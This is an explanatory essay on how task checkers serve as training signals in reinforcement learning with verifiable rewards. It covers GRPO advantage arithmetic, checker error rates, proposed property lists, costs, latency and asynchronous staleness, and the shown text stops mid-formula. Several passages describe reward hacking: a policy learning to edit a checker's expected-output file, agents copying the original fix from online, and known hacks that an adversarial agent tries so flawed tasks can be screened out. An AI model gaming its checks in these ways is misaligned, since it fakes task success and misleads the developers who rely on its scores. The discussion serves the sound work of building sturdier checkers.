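# What makes a task's checker usable as a training signal

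## How a checker's score trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models by trial and error. A model attempts a task, an automatic checker scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task might be a competition problem with a known answer, a bug fix that tests can confirm, or a theorem whose proof a program can check line by line. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to show the model how to do the task. The method still depends on a checker, and checkers vary greatly in what they cost, how often they err, and how reliable they remain once a model starts training against them.

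The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a plain verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous. In that paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's average score on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. In 2026, developers use the approach well beyond mathematics and code. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, for web search, tool use and office work as well as reasoning. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI and found fast growth in business tasks such as filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets.

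### One training step

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible attempts. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the first word to the final answer or submitted file. A *checker*, which many papers call a *verifier*, is any procedure that takes a task and an attempt and returns a score. Answer keys, test suites, proof checkers, models acting as judges, and people can all be checkers. Developers mix these freely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used rules or test cases for tasks that were easy to verify, and a model grading against a written rubric for tasks that weren't.

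Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used way to train a model on scores. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of GRPO into four steps: sample, score, normalize and update.

To sample, the software has the policy attempt one task several times. These attempts, called rollouts, differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 rollouts per question, DeepSeek-R1 used 16, and the K2-Horizon team used from 8 for instruction following to 128 for tool use. The checker then scores every rollout, in the simplest case giving a 1 if it accepts the rollout and a 0 if it rejects it.

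Normalizing is the part that gives the method its name. A raw score means little by itself, since a pass on an easy task is routine and a pass on a hard one is news. Older methods dealt with this by training a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*:

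A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the rollout's score, m is the mean score of the group, and s is the group's standard deviation.

If the checker accepts 2 of the 8 rollouts in a group, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. Each accepted rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each rejected one is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. An accepted rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a rejected one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

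The last step changes the model. Leaving out some refinements, Rad and colleagues write the update as

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), η for the step size, G for the number of rollouts in the group, and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to rollout y on task x. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that rollout likelier. An advantage of +1.73 moves them that way. An advantage of −0.58 moves them the opposite way, with a third of the force. In the basic version the same advantage applies to every word of the rollout, so when a correct solution wanders for a page before it gets anywhere, the update reinforces the wandering too.

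The software then samples new rollouts from the updated policy and repeats the process. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that produced the AIME result, trained for 10,400 such steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts.

With pass-or-fail scores the arithmetic has a convenient general form. If the checker accepts a share p of the group, each accepted rollout gets +√((1 − p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). One success in eight earns +2.65, while seven successes in eight earn only +0.38 apiece and the lone failure takes −2.65. Rare outcomes get the strong push, in either direction. (If all the scores in a group are equal, there is nothing to compare and the group contributes no update.)

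The size of the reward, by contrast, does not affect the advantages. In Tulu 3, whose developers used an older algorithm, a correct answer earned 10 points. With 10 in place of 1 in the example above, the mean becomes 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same prompt. The formula also works with graded scores between 0 and 1, which the K2-Horizon team used for office work and tool use.

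### The score and the truth

Both formulas use the rollout's text to determine which words' probabilities to change, and the checker's score to set the direction and strength of the update. Neither contains a separate measure of whether the attempt was good, and the refinements don't add one. Clipping limits how much a single step can gain by changing the probability of any word. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy, which is an earlier version of the same model. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, the penalty was small and the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The K2-Horizon team did not use the penalty.

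For the purposes of training, the task is whatever the checker accepts. DeepSeekMath acknowledges that existing methods all fully "TRUST" the reward signal, and that even PRM800K, a set of mathematical reasoning steps carefully labeled by trained annotators, has errors in about a fifth of its labels.

Identifying a checker's mistakes requires a *ground-truth check* to compare it with. This is the ideal judgment of success or, since nobody has access to that, the most trusted judgment available, such as an expert reading the proof or a far larger set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use separate symbols for the reward the designer intends and the reward the checker gives. They add that the intended reward depends on what the designer chooses to count as success. A right answer that rests on broken reasoning is a success if the designer wants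 only right answers, but a failure that the checker missed if the designer wants valid reasoning.

A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests try it on three lists of positive numbers. A program that starts its running maximum at zero passes all three. On a list of negative numbers, it returns zero, which isn't in the list. The tests don't include such a list, so the wrong program gets full reward.

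A *false negative* is a correct attempt that the checker rejects. For example, if the answer key has 3/4 and the model answers 6/8, a checker that compares the two character by character returns a zero. (The rejection is correct if the task asked for lowest terms.) Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of checkers for mathematics, includes cases where the answer and the key use different units. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace wrong scores to either a faulty answer key or a faulty comparison with the key. They inspected 20 answers that an existing dataset had labeled incorrect and found that 8 were right. In some cases, the problem had several valid answers but the key listed only one.

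A checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right attempts that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two as 1 minus their sum. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong is a different quantity and can be far higher than the false-positive rate. Suppose the policy gets a hard task right 5 times in 100, and the checker accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 5 right ones and, on average, 4.75 wrong ones, so nearly half of the attempts that the update reinforces are wrong.

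If the checker makes one error of each kind on the group of eight attempts, two of which are correct, it rejects one correct attempt and accepts one wrong one.

| Rollouts | Score | Advantage in training | Advantage under a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, accepted | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 wrong, accepted (false positive) | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, rejected (false negative) | 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
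| 5 wrong, rejected | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, so the group's statistics don't show the error. The update reinforces the wrong attempt exactly as strongly as one of the right attempts, and it makes the other right attempt less likely.

An error on one attempt also changes the advantages of the others, because every advantage depends on the whole group. Suppose only one of the eight attempts is right, and the checker accepts it along with one wrong attempt. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 instead of the +2.65 it would have gotten from a perfect checker, so the false positive reduces its reinforcement by about a third.

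If the machine running an attempt crashes and the software records a zero, the attempt gets a negative advantage whenever others in its group succeed, regardless of what the policy did. The K2-Horizon team therefore discarded any group in which an attempt had failed for technical reasons. The team reasoned that removing only the failed attempt would skew the group's average, because some kinds of attempts, such as long ones with many tool calls, were more likely to fail.

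### Measuring a model and training one

The same checker can be used to benchmark a model and to train it. Barber and Denain describe companies that build practice environments, such as a code repository with a bug in it or a copy of a shopping site, each with tasks and a checker. AI labs use these environments for both purposes. An employee of one company that builds them put the demand for training at perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking. A checker that is good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for the other.

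A benchmark tests a model that is no longer being trained, so its attempts come from a fixed distribution. Errors in the checker make the reported score wrong, but they don't change the model, and they can be estimated. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 400. Someone grades 100 of the accepted attempts by hand, finds 5 wrong, and revises the total to about 380 (ignoring false negatives). The correction holds because the other 300 accepted attempts came from the same model under the same conditions as the 100 graded by hand.

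During training, the checker's verdicts change the model, and the changed model makes different attempts. DeepSeekMath compared training on correct solutions sampled from the starting model with training on correct solutions sampled from the current model. The two did about equally well early on, but later the current model's solutions gave a clear advantage. The paper attributes this to the model's output having moved well away from where it began. A hand-graded sample from the first day of training may therefore describe attempts the model no longer makes.

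Training also moves the policy toward whatever the checker accepts. On a task the policy can't yet solve, seven of eight rollouts might fail while the eighth passes only because of a gap in the tests. In a benchmark, that is one wrong verdict out of eight, but in training the eighth rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38 each. The next batch of attempts is then slightly more likely to pass through the same gap. Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from a theoretical result that GRPO raises the policy's success rate above its starting point. Because the proof works for any pass-or-fail reward, the "success" that increases is acceptance by the checker, including false positives.

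Both of a checker's error rates can therefore change over time as the policy changes, as Rad and colleagues note. One result in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests the change can be large. A checker that worked without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong attempts from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. This result compares models of different strength rather than one model over the course of training. Almost all the published error rates Gupta and Joshi collected come from audits on fixed sets of outputs, and they say nobody has directly measured, during training, how far such audits understate the problem.

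A model's average reward can rise without the model getting better at the full task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), researchers trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. Their checker gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed the proof. The average reward rose quickly. The researchers took this as a sign that the model could learn from the signal, but not as evidence that it had become better at writing verified programs, because a model can gain a good deal of partial credit by producing more code that merely compiles. Checking for that improvement requires a separate count of the programs that pass the full proof.

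## The lists of properties that have been proposed

Since 2025, several researchers and companies have listed the properties a task needs before a model can learn from its scores. The lists overlap, but they often use different words for the same property, and in one case they use a single phrase for several properties.

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei named five properties in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Objective truth means everyone agrees which solutions are good. A task is fast to verify if checking a solution takes a few seconds, and scalable to verify if many checks can run at once. Low noise means the verdict correlates as closely as possible with the quality of the solution. Continuous reward means it's easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

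Wei thinks the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 has all five properties. Everyone agrees that smaller is better. A program can test a packing for overlaps in moments, many copies can run at once, and the size of the outer hexagon determines which of two valid packings is better.

Wei adds that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties but most lack continuous reward, since a solution either passes or fails. He suggests averaging the pass-or-fail results over many examples. That average ranks models, but it doesn't rank eight attempts at one problem, as GRPO and his own definition require.

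Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025 of conditions for the environment in which the model works. The environment has to be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (the model can make many attempts), and rewardable (some automated process can score any attempt). He did not specify how accurate the score must be.

Accuracy takes up most of the list in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Scalability asks whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay faithful on varied and adversarial inputs, and under pressure from a model that keeps getting stronger. (The team argues that most existing checkers manage only two of the three.)

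The people Barber and Denain interviewed, who build training tasks for a living, consistently put robustness to reward hacking first, and one called it "the minimum." Several also wanted tasks easy enough for the policy to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, so that there is a success to compare with the failures. Some also wanted a spread of difficulties and tasks that draw on common skills.

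The newest list is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. For tasks a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal, Reflection wants a verifier to match the task description, cover every requirement, and resist reward hacking.

### The lists side by side

The table sorts these entries under six properties: cost per check, latency (how soon the score returns), reward density (how much information a score gives the learner about which attempts were better), noise (how often the verdict is wrong), coverage (how much of the goal the checker tests) and resistance to exploitation (how accurate the verdicts remain once a policy trains against them).

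| Property | Wei | Karpathy | Qwen team | Builders, in Barber and Denain | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | scalable to verify | efficient | scalability | – | – |
| Latency | fast to verify | efficient | – | – | – |
| Reward density | continuous reward | – | – | calibrated difficulty | – |
| Noise | low noise | – | faithfulness | – | alignment with the task description |
| Coverage | low noise | – | faithfulness | – | comprehensive coverage |
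| Resistance to exploitation | no entry; partly low noise | – | robustness | robustness to reward hacking | robustness to reward hacking |
| Outside the six | objective truth | resettable, rewardable | – | spread of difficulty, common skills | – |

Some of these placements are rough. Wei's "scalable" refers to running checks in parallel. I/O limits or a shortage of experts could prevent that however much the developer spends, but for an automatic checker it mostly depends on how many machines the developer can afford. Karpathy's "efficient" covers the whole attempt, not just the check.

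No list covers all six properties. Wei leaves out exploitation. Karpathy leaves out everything about the quality of the score, and the Qwen team leaves out latency and reward density. The builders' priorities omit the price and speed of a check. They also omit coverage, although one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many programs pass the unit tests but only some make good engineering trade-offs.

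A list may omit a property that its author considered. Reflection's three entries don't include reward density, for example, but the team dealt with it at another stage by discarding terminal tasks that a strong model failed in all of a set number of attempts.

### What "low noise" combines

Wei's definition of low noise is a correlation, and very different checkers can have the same correlation. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a programming task, of which 500 are right. Three checkers each accept all 500 right attempts and 50 of the wrong ones, for different reasons:

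- A flaky checker runs on a faulty machine, which reports a pass for one wrong attempt in ten at random.
- An incomplete checker never tries an empty list, and 50 of the wrong programs fail only on empty lists.
- An editable checker keeps the expected outputs in a file that the policy can change, and in 50 attempts the policy changed them.

All three checkers have a correlation of 0.90 between verdict and truth, but training affects them differently. The policy can't learn to exploit the flaky checker's mistakes, because no kind of wrong program passes more often than any other. With the incomplete checker, a program that crashes on an empty list gets the same reward as one that doesn't, so the policy gains no reward by fixing the crash, though it still loses reward for other bugs.

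The editable checker is worse because changing the file works every time, even when the policy can't solve the task. Each update therefore makes the policy change the file more often. Suppose that after some training, 600 of 1,000 attempts change the file, 200 solve the task, and 200 fail without changing it. The correlation has fallen from 0.90 to 0.25, although the developer hasn't changed the checker's code.

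Evidence from real training runs is consistent with this. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that the structure of a checker's errors mattered more than their rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted wrong attempts of a kind the policy could learn to produce, training plateaued or collapsed, sometimes even if such errors were rare at the start.

Low noise also doesn't guarantee good coverage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a strong model graded answers against a written rubric, and the share of criteria it wrongly credited didn't grow during training, although it had with a weak judge. Even so, judges working without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric contained the wrong criteria, which a more accurate judge can't fix.

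Some exploitation doesn't count as noise under Wei's definition. The Qwen team describes coding agents that look up the original fix online and submit it, which the team classes as a false positive because the agent passed without solving the problem. But the submitted code may be excellent, in which case the verdict accurately reflects the quality of the solution. Adding tests wouldn't help, since the original fix would pass those too.

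Reflection's procedures show why it's useful to distinguish these failures, since each needs its own audit. To catch inconsistent scoring in terminal tasks, the Beam team required a reference solution to get full reward in all five runs and a script that did nothing to get zero in all five. To catch exploits, the team had an adversarial agent with a catalog of known hacks try to earn full reward without a proper solution, and threw out every task on which the agent succeeded.

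For software engineering tasks, one model looked for requirements that the tests enforced but the description didn't state. Where practical, it wrote an alternative program that fit the description and checked whether the tests rejected it. Another model looked for missing tests by listing the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, then checking whether violating each requirement would make a test fail. The team couldn't use a single correlation measurement to decide which of these problems to fix.

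### Agreement as a precondition

Objective truth differs in kind from the other four properties Wei lists, because a checker has no error rate unless attempts are right or wrong in some settled sense.

Companies' practical advice on grading treats agreement in much the same way. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers training a model on their own tasks, starts its checklist with whether qualified experts reach the same answers when they work independently with only the instructions and information the model gets. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) applies a similar test to benchmarks: two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

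Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a formal account of what happens when they don't. Let X be the task as written and Y the target output. The reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the task, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that reading the task removes. If the task settles the output completely, R* is 1. Otherwise the shortfall has two parts:

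1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from information that exists but is missing from the task. The subjective gap, δ_u, comes from matters of taste or judgment that have no fixed answer.

Suppose experts judge whether contract clauses are unusual, and "yes" and "no" are equally common overall. The uncertainty about a randomly chosen expert's verdict is then 1 bit. If the experts split 80 to 20 on every clause, 0.72 bits remain once the clause is known, so R* is 0.28. If telling them which country's law applies would move the split to 90 to 10, and no further information would change it, 0.47 bits would still remain. So δ_r, the uncertainty due to not knowing the country, is 0.25, and δ_u, the uncertainty due to the experts' lasting disagreement, is 0.47.

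Majumdar proves that no model of any size can exceed R*, and that added context can close at most the resolvable gap. The proof is about models that produce outputs, but the same reasoning limits a checker that sees only the task and the attempt. Whichever verdict it gives on a clause, at least one expert in ten will disagree, even if it is told the country. A free, instant and tamper-proof checker would have the same problem. An answer key hides the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because the key records one expert's verdict and another expert might have written a different key.

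Majumdar sorts tasks into three classes on this basis. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code are fully verifiable because they have no gap. Factual questions and code with ambiguous specifications are ideally verifiable, because supplying the missing context could in principle close the gap. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable. This last class is rather broad, since it includes any task with a subjective gap above zero. A task on which 2 out of 100 experts disagree with the rest is in the same class as poetry, although its scores would be far more useful for training.

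The agreement that matters is about which attempts are acceptable, so a task can have many right answers without any disagreement. Thousands of different programs can meet one specification, and informed judges may accept all of them. Majumdar therefore treats programs that behave the same way as equivalent, which brings the ceiling for fully specified code back to 1.

When experts disagree, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task until they agree. This works well when the cause is missing information. For example, the Qwen team found coding tasks whose instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and including those discussions would provide the missing information.

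When judges disagree about taste, rewriting can produce agreement by changing what they judge. Judges who differ over which short story is better will agree about word counts and spelling, and a checker could score both almost perfectly. But training on those scores would teach very little about writing a good story, so the rewriting would have replaced the disagreement with a coverage problem.

### Resetting belongs to the environment

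Karpathy's first condition, that the environment be resettable, is necessary for a different reason. Barber and Denain distinguish the environment from the task. The environment is the set of actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, while the task is a prompt and a grader. Resetting restores the surroundings, for example by returning a code repository to its original commit or a copy of a travel site to its original bookings.

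The attempts that GRPO compares must all start from the same state. If the first attempt books the last cheap room and the booking stays in the database, the second attempt faces a harder task. Its lower score may be accurate, but comparing the two scores no longer shows which attempt was better.

A task can have a good checker even if nobody can reset its environment. A signed contract makes it easy to check whether a salesperson closed a deal, but the salesperson can't have the same first conversation with the customer eight times. Conversely, most mathematics problems are easy to restart because they need no environment beyond the prompt, but their checkers may still mark right answers wrong.

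Surveys of environments use different categories. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses four dimensions: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. It includes a reliable verifier as only one part of correctness.

The separation isn't perfect in practice. Reflection at first ran the model and the verifier in the same runtime for its synthetic terminal tasks, so anything the model left behind could affect the verifier's result. The team found that this setup generally didn't resist reward hacking and moved the verifier to a separate runtime. Running the checker in a clean environment is therefore part of making it resistant to exploitation, even though resetting the model's workspace between attempts is not.

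### The properties change over time

All six properties depend on the task together with its tools, its answer key and the model attempting it. Moving the verifier made Reflection's terminal tasks harder to hack without changing their requirements. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can make a task much easier to verify.

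The properties also change as the model improves. One person told Barber and Denain that tasks with a 0% pass rate can become learnable after some training, and that a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The prompt and the grader stay the same, but the scores go from useless to informative and then become less useful again.

A stronger model can also expose mistakes that a weaker one would never have run into. Anthropic describes a flight-booking benchmark in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but by Anthropic's account it had found a better solution for the customer. (The airline might have graded it differently.)

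## Cost and latency: how many checks can be afforded, and how soon they return

A developer pays for a checker in two ways. Building it is a fixed cost: someone writes the answer key or the tests, sets up the machine that runs them, and makes sure they work. Each verdict then has a marginal cost, which might be a moment of computer time or an hour of an expert's. The total for N verdicts is

C = F + N · c

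where F is the fixed cost and c is the marginal cost.

N gets large quickly. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks, samples 64 rollouts for each, and goes through the whole set 5 times. That makes 10,000 × 64 × 5 = 3.2 million verdicts. At a tenth of a cent each, they cost $3,200. At $100 of expert time each, they cost $320 million. (A model acting as judge falls somewhere in between, and a small judge costs less than a large one.)

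Wei's advice in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* amounts to spending more on F to reduce c. Checking an answer to a competition problem can mean solving the problem again, but an answer key reduces the check to comparing two expressions. In the example above, an expert who charges $100 per problem could write all 10,000 keys for $1 million, and a program could then make the 3.2 million comparisons for $3,200. This saves about $319 million because the expert looks at each problem once instead of 320 times.

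This works because every attempt at a problem can use the same key. Wei's example of a harder case is "Name a Dutch soccer player." A list of famous players would settle many answers, but someone would still have to look up the obscure ones. Essays are harder still to check because each one can make new factual claims, and Wei notes that checking them might take longer than writing the essay.

Even answer keys can be too expensive to buy for every problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) spends a set budget on correct answers for the problems where they should help training most. For the rest, it combines the model's own answers into a guess at the right one. This lowers the fixed cost, but some guesses will be wrong.

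In software engineering, the setup work can rule out a checker altogether. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists what is needed to test a bug fix automatically: an isolated copy of the code repository, the right version of every library it depends on, a selection of relevant tests, and scripts that run the tests and read the results. Automated tools can set this up for only a limited share of repositories, and many private or old codebases have no usable tests.

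### The cost of the attempts

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. These prices cover the prompt, the grader and quality control. The environment can cost extra. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Hundreds of tasks can share one replica, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the price of each.

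At $1,000 per task, the 10,000 tasks in the example cost $10 million, or about $3 per verdict. Running the checker once costs about $0.001, so for an automatic checker nearly all the money goes into construction.

The attempts cost money too, often more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost of the computing for one task in one training run as

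500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480

Staff at Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI labs, estimate that the computing for each task costs $2,400 over the task's life, assuming a lab uses it five times across its research and production runs. They conclude that labs should pay more for tasks.

Their estimate depends heavily on the price of output and the length of transcripts. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the value of the computing because a lab could have sold the same capacity to customers, but that holds only if customers are waiting to buy it. The 500,000 tokens are a forecast. Transcripts they had seen averaged around 100,000 tokens at the time, and they assumed another year of fivefold growth. At 100,000 tokens, the figures are $96 per run and $480 over the task's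 life.

They also take the group size of 64 from "the DeepSeek-R1 training run," but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. With 16 rollouts per group, the original estimate falls to $120 per run and $600 in total.

The argument about waste can still hold with smaller numbers. Suppose a developer can buy good tasks for $1,000 each or cheap ones for $300, but some of the cheap ones are useless because their checkers are broken. With $2,400 of computing per task, a good task costs $3,400 and a cheap one costs $2,700. The cheap tasks are the worse deal if more than about 21% of them are useless, because each working one then costs over $3,400. With $480 of computing per task, the threshold rises to 47%.

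A cheaper checker can therefore waste more money on attempts than it saves, and the more the attempts cost, the fewer bad tasks it takes to cancel the saving. This assumes that a more expensive checker is better, which isn't always true, since a mathematics problem with a short, unambiguous answer may need only an answer key. The calculation also leaves out the harm a bad task can do by rewarding the wrong behavior.

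Overall budgets are similarly weighted toward computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The figures are for different companies, but the gap is wide enough that Barber and Denain expect Anthropic also to spend far more on computing than on environments.

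### The wait between updates

Money can buy more checks per hour, but it often can't reduce the latency of a single check.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts for each update. If a check takes 3 seconds, one machine needs about 26 minutes to get through them all, and 512 machines need 3 seconds. A 513th machine makes no difference. The next batch of attempts should come from the updated policy, so in the simplest setup generation can't resume until the last verdict is in. The total time for U updates is

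T = U × (g + v + u)

where g is the time to generate the slowest attempt in a batch, v is the time for the slowest check, and u is the time to adjust the weights.

Over 1,000 sequential updates, a 3-second check adds 50 minutes of waiting, while a one-hour check adds 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Wei's example of a slow check is testing whether a new diet is good for people. If each trial takes two years, 1,000 updates take 2,000 years, no matter how many trials run in parallel for each update.

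Wei's standard of a few seconds per check is stricter than necessary when attempts are slow. In software tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that an attempt took an average of 2,308 seconds to produce and between 41 and 180 seconds to score, depending on the checker. At these averages, 1,000 updates would take about 27 days with the fastest checker and 29 days with the slowest, not counting the time for the updates themselves. A developer in this position could use a much more careful checker with little effect on training time.

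In machine learning engineering tasks, the model has to run slow code repeatedly before it submits anything. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that executing a program once took nearly 200 seconds on standard tasks, since the program typically trains a model of its own. If each of 8 rollouts runs 20 programs, one task requires almost 9 hours of execution. Even if the rollouts run in parallel, each one takes over an hour.

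Short delays also cost money when there are enough of them. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) timed four kinds of systems for running a coding agent's commands. (They work at Daytona, which sells one of the four kinds, hosted sandboxes.) A trajectory of 150 commands took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, excluding the model's computation and the scoring. Over a million trajectories, the difference is 5,316 hours of machine time. Adding machines can shorten the wait, but those hours still have to be paid for. In the earlier example of 3.2 million verdicts, one extra second per check would add 889 machine-hours.

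### Training while verdicts are pending

In synchronous training, as *DORA* (2026) defines it, a step can't begin until every attempt from the previous step is complete. Many systems avoid the resulting idle time by training asynchronously, with some machines generating attempts while others update the model with whatever scored attempts have arrived. Version 100 of the policy might produce an attempt whose score arrives when training has reached version 110.

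The verdict is still correct, since a valid proof stays valid, but the attempt now comes from an older policy. This mismatch is called staleness. If 2 of 8 attempts by the older policy succeeded, each success gets an advantage of +1.73. If the current policy would succeed 6 times in 8, a success should now get only +0.58. The stale update therefore reinforces each success three times as strongly as it should, when the model has already largely learned the behavior.

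The usual correction multiplies each word's contribution by the ratio

ρ = π_current / π_old

which compares the probability that each policy gives to the word. If the old policy gave it 0.4 and the current one gives it 0.2, the word counts half as much. The correction can't supply attempts that the older policy never made, and on its own it leaves the advantages as they were. *COPC* (2026) treats "advantage staleness" as a separate problem with its own correction.

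Developers also limit how stale an attempt may be. DORA calls this limit K, the largest allowed number of versions between the policy that made the attempt and the one being trained. If a verdict takes time L to return, asynchronous training can advance the policy by at most about K versions in that time, so U updates take at least roughly U × L / K. The table applies this formula to 1,000 updates, counting only the wait for verdicts.

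| Time per check | Synchronous | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 days | 2.6 days | 16 hours |
| 1 week | 19 years | 1.2 years | 16 weeks |
| 2 years | 2,000 years | 125 years | 31 years |

Asynchrony makes one-hour checks practical, but the diet trial remains impractical. For checks of intermediate length, the benefit depends on how large K can be before training breaks down.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, using ordinary GRPO without special corrections for staleness. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics problems and let the generating machines fetch the latest weights only every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They also varied the learning rate (the size of each update). Whether a run collapsed, meaning that its average reward fell suddenly and severely, depended on the product of the interval and the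 learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less remained stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed.

Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the largest safe step. If the interval grows from 8 to 32, each step has to be about a quarter of the size, so moving the weights the same distance takes about four times as many updates. (Distance moved is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned.) The extra updates use up part of the time that asynchrony saves.

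Training can also collapse late. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, rewards improved at first and then collapsed at update 320. Halving the learning rate doubles the time before a run fails if the run is still above the boundary, so a short trial can make an unstable setting look safe. The main grid had only one run per setting, but Song and colleagues repeated the interval-32 runs on the larger Llama model with three random seeds and got the same collapse times.

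Corrections considerably raise the limit on how old attempts can be. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO collapsed when attempts were 32 updates old. At 16 updates, its corrected method averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 53.8% for synchronous training of the same model, while other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower. *COPC*'s method remained stable with attempts 64 updates old and ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous training with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Most of the other asynchronous methods tested on its search tasks collapsed late in training.

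A slow checker is only one source of staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model is writing an attempt from the staleness that builds up while the finished attempt waits in a pool for the trainer. Staleness from waiting was high when the pool had a persistent backlog. With such a backlog, a faster checker would only put attempts into the queue sooner. Tightening the limit on staleness keeps the data fresher but can leave the generating machines or the trainer idle.

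Asynchronous training also works poorly when some attempts take much longer to check than others. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) trained a small model to write programs for Kaggle competitions, where the score depends on how well a program's predictions match hidden data. On one text-classification task, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Other solutions scored higher but took longer to run.

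They explain the bias with a formula for the number of scored attempts of type x in a period T:

n_x ≈ π(x) · T / Δt_x

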